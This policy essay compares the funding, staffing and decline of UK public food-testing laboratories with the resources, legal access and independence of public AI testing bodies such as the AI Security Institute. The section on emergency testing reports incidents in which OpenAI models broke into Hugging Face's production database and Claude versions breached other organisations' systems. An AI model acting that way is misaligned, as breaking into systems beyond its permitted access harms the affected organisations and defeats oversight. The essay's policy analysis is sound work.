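The kind of fault also matters, because a total that counts a misplaced date and a poisonous ingredient as one failure each is a poor measure of danger. In 2025/26 the Food Standards Agency classed 24 per cent of the 621 samples with label checks as unsatisfactory, compared with 10 per cent of the 295 it tested for contaminants. In 2024/25 it reported labelling irregularities in 21 per cent of products, most of them technical, such as the wrong typeface for allergen information.

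Scotland's targeted programme has a much higher pass rate than the FSA's surveys, but it tests different things. About half of its 2023-24 samples were for microbiological tests, and Food Standards Scotland reported that only two of those 614 were unsatisfactory. In the same programme, 85 per cent of 68 coffees made with milk alternatives contained enough milk protein to trigger an allergic reaction, although officers had told the coffee shops they had an allergy.

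Those coffees account for 58 of about 94 failures that year. Without them, Scotland's overall failure rate would have been about 3 per cent instead of nearly 8. The following year's report, Food Standards Scotland's *Annual targeted food sampling programme 2024-25*, shows that all 52 milk lattes tested for soya and almond passed. The failure rate for the whole programme fell to just under 3 per cent. Officers had checked the coffee for something different, so the fall is not evidence that Scottish food had become much safer.

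Even a targeted programme can show that a suspicion was wrong. In 2023-24, FSS tested 160 frozen pork and beef products for other meats and found none, which gave officials reason to look elsewhere. The FSA checked 40 goat meat samples for the same kind of fraud in 2025-26, and 22 failed, including 20 that were entirely sheep. Neither result measures how often shops mislabel meat in general.

### Scotland's shopping basket

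A survey meant to describe the market needs a different design, and MacDonald, Kennedy and Rose (2023) proposed one for FSS in *Shopping Basket Survey Design*. They define a non-targeted survey as one that uses representative foods to cover the population's whole diet instead of concentrating on high-risk hazards. Repeated over several years, such a survey can show whether standards are rising or falling and may reveal unsuspected problems.

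MacDonald and colleagues' method starts with data on what Scottish households buy. Each food receives a share of the samples in proportion to the amount bought, and planners can then adjust that share for risk. Milk and soft drinks each make up 14 per cent of purchases by volume, for example, but after the adjustment milk would receive 20 per cent of the samples and soft drinks 8 per cent. The researchers also added honey, herbs, spices and infant food by hand, because these matter for surveillance even though people buy little of them.

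Such adjustments are sensible when money is short, but they make the survey less neutral. Its overall failure rate would need reweighting to match what people buy. The list of hazards also comes from a database of problems already reported around the world, so the survey can find a known hazard in an unsuspected food but is less likely to find one that nobody has reported.

Food Standards Scotland (FSS) then ran a pilot with 311 samples of 59 kinds of food, bought from six retailers that it says together have 84 per cent of the Scottish market. In December 2025, FSS said the pilot had proved the concept, but it gave no failure rate. FSS's *Our scientific research and evidence* lists a report on the pilot dated 1 October 2026.

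Whatever the failure rate, the pilot could show something about the basket as a whole but very little about single foods such as bread or yoghurt, because it took only about five samples of each. If all 311 samples had been random and had passed the same test, FSS could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such products were bad. But if 10 per cent of one kind of food were bad, five samples would have a 41 per cent chance of including a bad one. If 1 per cent were bad, the chance would be 5 per cent.

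The pilot also left out small shops, where the FSA's surveys have found more problems. FSS consulted the six retailers throughout so that they would agree on what to do about bad results. By contrast, the FSA's laboratories bought their 2025/26 samples covertly, without warning the sellers. Consultation probably made the pilot easier to run, but it would weaken the results if retailers knew in advance which products FSS would buy and when.

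MacDonald and colleagues could not calculate the best sample size for each hazard without knowing how much contamination levels varied and how precise FSS wanted the answer to be. The FSA's claim that nobody can set an ideal number of samples rests on the same lack of data. That is a good reason not to adopt an arbitrary target, but a regulator can still choose what share of bad products it wants to be able to detect and calculate how many samples it needs. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fault that affects 1 per cent of products, it needs about 300 random samples, and for 0.1 per cent about 3,000.

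A regulator with money for 1,000 samples could therefore use 700 to follow up suspicions and choose 300 at random. It would keep most of the benefits of targeting and have a reasonable chance of noticing a fairly common problem elsewhere. The FSA found in 2022 that council budget cuts had affected sampling for unknown or emerging problems most. It had increased its own targeted surveillance in response. But targeting cannot fully replace those lost samples, because some of the suspicions that guide it come from unexpected results.

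### What companies test and what they share

A company tests mainly to protect itself. A supermarket has good reason to check that its own beef is beef, because a scandal would cost it far more than the test, but it has much less reason to test goat meat from an independent butcher or chocolate that someone else imports. Of the 45 Dubai-style chocolates in the FSA's survey, 36 were known to come from abroad, and most were from smaller brands or ranges of imported products. Tens of thousands of tests by large companies could have missed these products.

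The figure of 50,000 tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the companies tested. If most were repeated checks on a few valuable ingredients, they would give strong protection against fraud in those ingredients and none against fraud in others. The FSA's 2022 paper gives the total but no failure rate or breakdown by food.

Companies also have reasons to keep test results private. Disclosing a bad result may reveal a supplier's name, damage a brand or help a competitor. If a test shows that a supplier has diluted an expensive oil, the buyer can end the contract without telling the supplier's other potential customers. Sharing results through an industry network reduces this problem, but only if companies agree to take part.

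Regulators are still working out how to get companies' test results. According to Pierce, the Food-Microbiology Intelligence Network, a project for sharing companies' microbiology results, was entering its second pilot year in September 2026. The organisers had yet to finalise its security and the process for importing data. If it works, officials will be able to see patterns in far more tests than they could afford to buy.

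Even then, a few hundred public tests could check the companies' figures and make thousands of private tests much more credible. Suppose companies report that 0.5 per cent of a product is bad when the true share is 2 per cent. In 300 independent random samples, a public laboratory would find six bad ones on average, instead of the one or two that the companies' figure implies. It would find four or more about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent if the companies were right.

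Company results cannot replace an enforcement sample in a prosecution. So industry testing can reduce the number of public tests a country needs, but the country still needs a laboratory that can do them.

### The closure of the Forensic Science Service

The remaining public tests could all go to private laboratories. The Food Standards Agency considered that possibility in 2022 and looked for lessons in the closure of the Forensic Science Service, a government-owned company that analysed evidence for the police. It included a short case study of the closure in its paper to the board.

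In 2010 the Home Office announced that it would wind down the Forensic Science Service over two years, saying the service was losing £2 million of taxpayers' money a month. The service closed in 2012. The government had assumed that private companies could reliably take over the service's share of forensic work, which was about 60 per cent.

According to the FSA, that assumption proved false. Police forces expanded their own laboratories, which came to handle 80 per cent of the work. Police spending on forensic services fell from about £120 million in 2008 to about £50 million in 2019, roughly 0.4 per cent of the police budget. The 2019 figure may cover only work bought from outside suppliers, in which case part of the fall reflects the move to police laboratories. Companies concentrated on profitable tests, and unusual ones became expensive, hard to find or unavailable.

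Randox, a private supplier, then suspended its toxicology work after allegations of data manipulation. Another supplier, Key Forensic Services, went into administration, a form of insolvency, and made more errors afterwards. Police waited longer for results and courts had to delay trials. The science committees of the House of Commons and the House of Lords found significant failings in how the government had passed the work to companies and individual police forces.

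Key Forensic Services ran out of money, which is a risk in any market where customers cut their spending and suppliers compete on price. The allegations against Randox, by contrast, were about whether customers could trust its results. More money might have kept Key Forensic Services open, but it doesn't necessarily prevent data manipulation, which can also happen in a public laboratory.

The FSA's case study is useful evidence, but it does not show that public provision would have been better. It has no figures for errors or delays before 2012, and the public service was losing a lot of money. The agency was also using the case to argue against one of its own options, so it had reason to emphasise what went wrong. Police budgets fell over the same period, which would have put pressure on a public laboratory too.

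Food testing also has shrinking public budgets and competing suppliers. Councils are worse placed than the police in one respect, because a police force can move work into its own laboratory, while few councils in England and Wales still have one. But a private food laboratory can also sell tests to manufacturers and supermarkets, which makes it less likely to fail but makes public work easier for it to give up.

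### Reliance on one private supplier

The FSA did not name the private supplier that did most of the official food testing in England and Wales in 2022, but it was probably Public Analyst Scientific Services. A supplier of that size can keep down the cost of each test, but nobody else could take over its work quickly. If it left the market, the other laboratories would have to double their output if it had been doing half of the testing, or quadruple it if it had been doing three-quarters. They could not easily do this with so few public analysts, even if they had the instruments.

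The supplier's position could also raise prices. A council that puts its testing out to tender may receive only one or two serious bids, and a company that knows this has less reason to keep its price low. The three remaining council laboratories still give councils an alternative.

Private laboratories that test official samples must meet the same accreditation rules as public ones, and a public analyst with the same qualification signs the certificate. This is a good answer to doubts about their quality. In the 2025/26 survey, the Food Standards Agency required both council and company laboratories to use methods suitable for official samples. The methods had to be accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories wherever possible, and fully validated where no accredited method was available.

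This is a strong reason to trust a single result from a private official laboratory as much as one from a council laboratory. Comparing the two groups' results in proficiency tests would be the best further check.

Accreditation helps much less with the other risks. It doesn't require a laboratory's owner to keep offering a particular test, to hold spare staff for an emergency or to stay in business. It also doesn't affect which foods councils choose to sample. A country could have excellent accredited laboratories and still miss a fraud because nobody sent them the right product.

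### Whether less testing has caused harm

The most important question is whether the fall in public testing has led to more fraud, contamination or illness. When the FSA asked its board to support the laboratories in 2022, it cited closures, missing tests and the risk of a poor response to an incident, but no study linking the fall in sampling to harm. It also did not estimate the size of any harm.

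Without such a study, records of detected fraud are a poor guide to how common fraud is. If 5 per cent of products were fraudulent every year and councils cut their random tests from 10,000 to 4,000, recorded fraud would fall by 60 per cent, from about 500 cases to about 200, although nothing had changed in the shops. Better targeting could hide this fall, or even produce a rise, because officers would find more fraud per test.

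Illness records avoid that problem, since people fall ill whether or not anyone tests their food. But they are a poor way to detect the problems for which testing has declined most. Someone who eats sheep sold as goat will usually notice nothing. Mould toxins cause harm through long exposure, so a doctor is unlikely to trace an illness to one contaminated food. Undeclared allergens are an exception, because they can cause an immediate and severe reaction.

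Most recorded food poisoning comes from microbes, and councils' microbiological sampling held up better than their chemical sampling. Foodborne illness has recently increased in the UK, according to Pierce, and researchers planned a workshop to understand why. Food Standards Scotland also wants to study rising reports of intestinal infections, including how many come from food. Until that work is done, it would be wrong to blame the increase on the closure of public analysts' laboratories.

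A national study of intestinal illness may help answer part of the question because it can improve estimates of how many people fall ill and from which microbes. Its researchers recruited more than 7,000 people and tested almost 5,500 samples for 21 bacteria, viruses and parasites. By September 2026 they had nearly finished their analysis. The study was not designed to measure food fraud or chemical contamination.

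A direct study of the effects of less testing could compare councils that cut sampling early with similar councils that cut it later. The researchers would need a measure of food standards that did not depend on the councils' own tests, such as a survey that bought the same foods at random in every area. They would also have to separate the effect of less sampling from that of fewer inspections, because many councils cut both at the same time. Because food is often sold outside the area where it is made, a council that stopped testing might also harm shoppers elsewhere, which would make the difference between areas smaller than the true effect.

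Deterrence would be even harder to measure. A dishonest trader may care about the chance of being caught, but probably has only a rough idea of how often the council takes samples. Fraud might therefore rise years after testing fell, once traders noticed the drop.

Without a study of this kind, nobody can say how much harm, if any, the loss of samples caused. The absence of a scandal on the scale of horsemeat does not show that the loss was harmless, because a network that tests less is also less likely to discover one.

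Repeated non-targeted surveys could at least show whether standards are changing, but they would have to be larger than Scotland's pilot. A regulator would need about 2,300 random samples in each survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of bad products from 1 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each survey would cost about £380,000 at the roughly £165 that FSS paid per targeted sample in 2023-24, and more if every sample were tested for many hazards. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take only about 430 samples per survey.

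## What the record implies for public bodies that test AI systems

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Grants pay for the institute, so unlike the food laboratories, it does not lose income when it runs fewer tests. But it has no legal right of access to the models it tests, and AI companies and foreign governments can withhold them. Private auditors that depend on fees from AI companies would be more exposed to the pressures that shrank the food laboratories.

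In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew lessons for AI from the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper covered how a regulator should approve a product. The food laboratories' record is more relevant to whether a government can keep its testers paid, staffed and equipped for decades.

### Budgets, staff and legal powers in late 2026

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it will receive an additional £120 million. Its budget will rise to about £106 million a year if that money covers three years, or about £90 million if it covers five.

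The US counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million, close to £66 million, so the comparison probably leaves out the new money. The US body was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

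The European Union has given its testers more legal power. Article 92 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses. The office also enforces other rules on these models, so its total budget is a poor measure of what the EU spends on testing.

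| Public body | Yearly public money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | £66 million | The whole institute, before the new money |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, US | About $10 million | The whole centre |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, UK | £36.8 million planned for 2023/24 | Assessing and testing vaccines and blood products |
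| Food Standards Agency, UK | £2.1 million in 2022-25 | National support for food laboratories, on top of what councils pay for tests |

The two AI figures are the most comparable because the bodies do similar work. The AISI budget is about 31 times the national support for food laboratories, but this ratio exaggerates the gap because councils pay for most food testing and AISI does research as well as testing.

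AI companies have far more money than any of these bodies. In July 2026 Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that the leading companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. AISI's £66 million is about 0.013 per cent of that.

Companies spend most of their money on building and running AI systems, so those two sums are not comparable as measures of testing. It would be fairer to compare AISI's budget with what the companies spend on checking their own models for dangers, but Dixon's figure does not separate out that spending.

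The gap in total spending still matters more for AI than for food. A test for beef in minced lamb costs the same whether a village butcher or a supermarket sold the mince, so a public analyst never needed a budget to match a supermarket's. AI models probably become more expensive to test as they improve. To find the limits of a model that can do a week's work by itself, testers need longer and harder tasks, and somebody has to write those tasks and check the results.

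### Getting hold of the models

AISI has skilled staff and good equipment, but it relies on companies to hand over their models before release. Britain's first public analysts had a similar problem, because no official had the power to take samples until 1872.

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused. The government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

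MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI by November 2026. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that companies will give access to new models, disclose incidents, or act when their own safety assessments differ from the institute's.

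A foreign government can also cut off access. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from the newest models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed its tests, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the tests resumed after work with developers and the US government. AISI had kept its budget and staff throughout, but these could not make up for the lost access.

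Food testing has a weaker version of this problem, because an officer can still buy the food from a shop when a foreign laboratory is hard to reach. The closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. AISI can test such a model without permission, but if it finds a serious danger, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

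A bill before Parliament may give the government some power over access. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. It described the aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them.

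In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, Smith (2026) described much wider powers. She wrote that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope if, for example, an energy company used its model. These powers would cover many models already in use, but would not clearly give AISI access to every new model before release.

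Smith also objected that regulation already delays Britain's access to new AI. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. This is a reason for caution, but compulsory safety testing cannot have caused the British delays, because Britain had none. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU better indicates how much stricter AI rules might delay or prevent releases, though other European laws may account for part of it.

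In early December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still promised to pass the bill. Two weeks earlier, the MPs' committee had proposed a more direct remedy, an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session that would create a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a model's release.

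Public bodies that test AI systems would need an agreed limit on harm as well as access. Food analysts likewise needed an offence that prosecutors could prove, which Parliament created only in 1875. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm as the first of ten gaps in British AI safeguards. AISI can report that a model helps with a cyberattack, but without an agreed limit nobody can say whether the model has failed.

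### A fixed income and a growing workload

Unlike a food laboratory that councils pay by the sample, AISI receives the same grant whether it tests five models or fifty.

A fixed grant creates the opposite risk when the workload grows. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, estimated in the same Lords debate that 12 months amounts to three generations of the most advanced AI models. Suppose AISI had 60 people testing models from six companies. If each company released one major model a year, AISI could spend ten staff-years on each model. If each company released three, the same staff could spend only about 3.3 staff-years on each model.

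Outsiders might not notice a decline in an AI institute's testing. A food laboratory that runs a deficit eventually closes, and its name disappears from the official list. An overstretched AI institute could publish as many results as before while testing each model for less time and trying fewer ways around the model's safeguards. Staff-days per model would therefore be a better measure of the institute's condition than the number of models tested.

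AISI also depends on a single funder, so one government decision could halve its budget. The public analysts' network, by contrast, shrank one laboratory at a time because each council made its own decision. The small American budget shows that a government can want advanced AI without wanting to spend much on testing it.

In July 2026 the government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Tarassenko worried that the transition would make the institute lose momentum. The move gives AISI a powerful sponsor as long as the prime minister cares about AI, as Andy Burnham evidently does, but it also ties the institute more closely to one politician's priorities.

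For now the institute has unusually broad support. The trade association techUK asked the government for more AISI funding before the Budget, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). By contrast, the campaign to save public analysts came mostly from the profession and sympathetic politicians. But companies may support the institute because it tests their models free of charge and cannot stop a release. Their support could weaken if its results began to delay products.

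### Duties that arrive without money

Councils have a legal duty to appoint a public analyst, but no central budget pays for the samples. AISI is in nearly the reverse position, with a central budget and no statutory duty to test any particular model.

New legislation could repeat the food system's mistake. If Parliament created an AI regulator and told it to rely on AISI's evidence, the institute would have to test whatever the regulator needed and could no longer limit its work to what its staff could handle. MPs were already worried in 2024 that British regulators had too few resources compared with major developers, according to a committee statement carried by Wired-Gov.

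A simple safeguard would be to require ministers to publish each year what the new duties cost and who will pay. MPs considered a similar clause for councils in the Food Safety Act 1990 but left it out. Such a clause would make a shortfall visible before testing declined, though it would not force the Treasury to provide the money.

### Recruiting and keeping testers

AISI has at least 100 technical staff, more than five times as many as the UK's public analysts, who number fewer than 20. The law does not require AISI's recruits to hold one difficult qualification, as it does for public analysts. AISI's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it can evidently attract people whom AI companies would also want to hire.

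Few scientists trained as public analysts, partly because the shrinking laboratories offered so few posts. A public institute that tests AI faces a different staffing risk, because AI testers are in high demand and a company that spends billions on computing can easily outbid a government salary. The institute could have enough money for 100 posts and still lose the few people who know how to run its hardest tests. The MPs' committee made the same point more generally when it called for the government to protect AISI's access to talent.

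The American budget is much tighter. If an experienced researcher cost $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 researchers and nothing else. The centre may borrow staff and computers from other parts of government, but it could hardly cover as many kinds of danger as AISI does.

Hiring from AI companies can also create conflicts of interest. A public analyst is not allowed to have a stake in a food business in the area they serve. An AI tester who holds shares in a former employer, or hopes to return there, has some reason to be lenient when testing its model. A ban on hiring such people would remove much of the available expertise. Rules on shareholdings, and on which companies a new recruit may test, would remove less of it.

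### Tests that go out of date or that nobody orders

Food laboratories dropped rarely used tests because they could not afford to keep them accredited. AISI does not sell its tests, so it can keep a test ready even if no company wants it. Its research covers seven areas, including cyber misuse, the reliability of safeguards, and how AI could influence people's opinions.

Political attention could narrow this range instead. The October 2026 package put £165 million into protection against biological threats and £130 million into a cyber shield and a centre for finding software weaknesses. None of this money was for AISI itself, but it suggests which dangers ministers find most urgent. Research on how AI influences people has no comparable programme, so it might be easy to cut if the institute had to save money. AISI could guard against this by publishing a list of the tests it can run, like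 a food laboratory's accreditation schedule.

AI tests are also harder to maintain than food tests. A method for measuring mould toxins in pistachios can remain useful for decades, but a set of AI tasks may become useless within months if new models can solve all of them, because it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. An AI laboratory that doesn't keep developing new tests can therefore lose capability even if its budget and staff stay the same.

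Test results for AI systems also go out of date. A batch of mince changes little between the test and the meal, but an AI company can alter a model after testing or connect it to new tools that let it do more. AISI also cannot promise that today's protections will work on later models. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

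AISI's work partly resembles that of a national reference laboratory. It publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and anyone can use them without paying for their development. Publishing them could keep some skills available outside the institute if its budget fell. But the tools would still need updating, and outsiders would need access to the models.

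### Testing in an emergency

Several AI incidents in 2026 suggest that emergency demand could be large. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and accessed its production database. In separate incidents, four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems.

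Investigating such an incident requires records of what the models did, which the developer normally holds. If the developer refused to share them, adding investigators would help little.

Demand for help can rise suddenly. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Most such reports will not require testing a model, but even a small share could occupy specialists already busy with new releases.

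The government has started to pay for emergency capacity separately. Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026) reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, go rogue. AISI is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department on ways to contain such incidents.

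A dedicated unit avoids a weakness of the food system, in which nobody paid laboratories to keep staff or instruments in reserve. But it will probably recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI. If 20 people moved from AISI to the unit, Britain would have a new organisation but the same number of investigators. Joint exercises would help show whether the two bodies could handle, for example, three incidents in one week without abandoning tests of new models.

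### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Private auditors could add testers at little public expense. Audits under an Illinois law begin in 2028, and California provides for a registry of auditors. Several AI companies have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed putting testing, auditing and independent evaluators into law.

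These auditors would be paid for each audit, so they could face the same problem as a food laboratory that stopped receiving samples. The severity of the problem depends mainly on whether companies may stop buying audits. A law that makes each audit compulsory guarantees demand, as the law does for medicines laboratories that check batches of vaccine. Pledges and the voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 do not guarantee it, because companies can withdraw from them.

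Even if audits were compulsory, auditors would still have a reason to please the companies that pay them. An audit firm that delays an important release may not win the next contract, especially if a rival has a reputation for asking fewer questions. A registry can keep out unqualified firms but does not remove this incentive. One remedy is for a regulator to choose the auditor and bill the company. The auditor's next job would then depend on the regulator's opinion of its work.

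A reasonable objection to assigning auditors in this way is that an AI company may have to show an auditor its most valuable secrets, and it will want somebody it trusts to protect them. The company could be allowed to reject a proposed auditor once, with reasons, but not to choose the replacement.

Private auditors would also tend to concentrate on the tests that the law requires. Unusual tests could become expensive or disappear, as in the market after the Forensic Science Service closed. A public institute could keep those tests available and recheck a sample of the auditors' work. If private auditors examined 18 major models each year, AISI could repeat three or four of the audits in depth and publish any serious disagreement. Auditors who knew that their work might be rechecked would have less reason to overlook a problem.

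Disagreements would need a referee like the Government Chemist. Just as a council officer keeps part of a food sample in reserve, an AI developer could preserve the exact version that the auditor tested, so that the referee could repeat the test even after the developer had changed the model. A referee with the expertise and no connection to either side would be hard to find.

### Ways to pay for public testing

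The British government has so far relied on grants, and the AI Security Institute says its funding includes "long-term resourcing commitments". A multi-year grant lets managers hire people and start research that takes more than one budget year to produce results. The Food Standards Agency's grants to food laboratories lacked this advantage.

Parliament could guarantee a minimum budget and review the total each year. This would address the main objection to long grants, which is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to set a sensible budget five years ahead. If AISI had a minimum of £66 million, for example, a government could add money after a surge in new models but could not cut the institute's funding to the American level unless a later Parliament openly repealed the guarantee.

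EY suggested a levy of 0.01 per cent of food businesses' revenue. A levy on leading AI companies at the same rate, applied to the £500 billion they spend worldwide, would raise £50 million, about three-quarters of AISI's budget before the recent increase.

Britain could not easily collect a levy on worldwide spending, because most of the leading companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. It could more easily tax sales to British customers, but the rate would have to be higher. If those sales were £15 billion a year, a levy of 0.44 per cent would be needed to raise £66 million. That is still a small charge, and a company could not reduce it by submitting fewer models for testing.

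While testing is voluntary, charging for each test gives companies a reason to decline. If AISI split its £66 million budget equally among 18 models, it would have to charge about £3.7 million for each. Fees would therefore make sense only after Parliament had made testing compulsory. Even then, £3.7 million could be too much for a small developer or a university that wanted to publish an open-weight model. The regulator could exempt models below a certain level of capability, provided somebody checked the developer's claim that its model was below it.

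Companies can also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, alongside £100 million from the government. Credits let a laboratory use the companies' models without paying, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. This lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it does not have to judge its donors. A testing institute that relied on credits would be in a more awkward position, because a company unhappy with its results could make the next round of tests unaffordable by withholding them.

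The MPs' committee sees exporting AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers, as another possible source of income. Foreign customers could help pay for British expertise. But if AISI depended on sales, it would again have a reason to prefer popular tests, and its customers might include the companies it had to examine. AISI could avoid this by leaving commercial work to private firms, but it would then give up the income.

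Countries could instead share the cost of testing. The same model is often on sale in many countries, so one thorough test could serve all of them, much as one batch certificate for a vaccine is valid throughout the EU. According to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), AISI already co-ordinates an international network on AI measurement and evaluation and has agreements with the American centre and its counterpart in Singapore. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI safety in November 2027.

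Sharing would create the free-rider problem that Scotland's councils have, because a country that stopped paying would still benefit if the others published their results. Members could share some results only with those who pay, but withholding a warning about a dangerous model would defeat much of the purpose.

A shared laboratory would also need secure access to models in the countries where companies build them. AISI's agreement with the American centre evidently did not stop the US administration from blocking foreign testers. A treaty that guaranteed access might help smaller countries more than another laboratory would, but the American government would have to agree to it, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.
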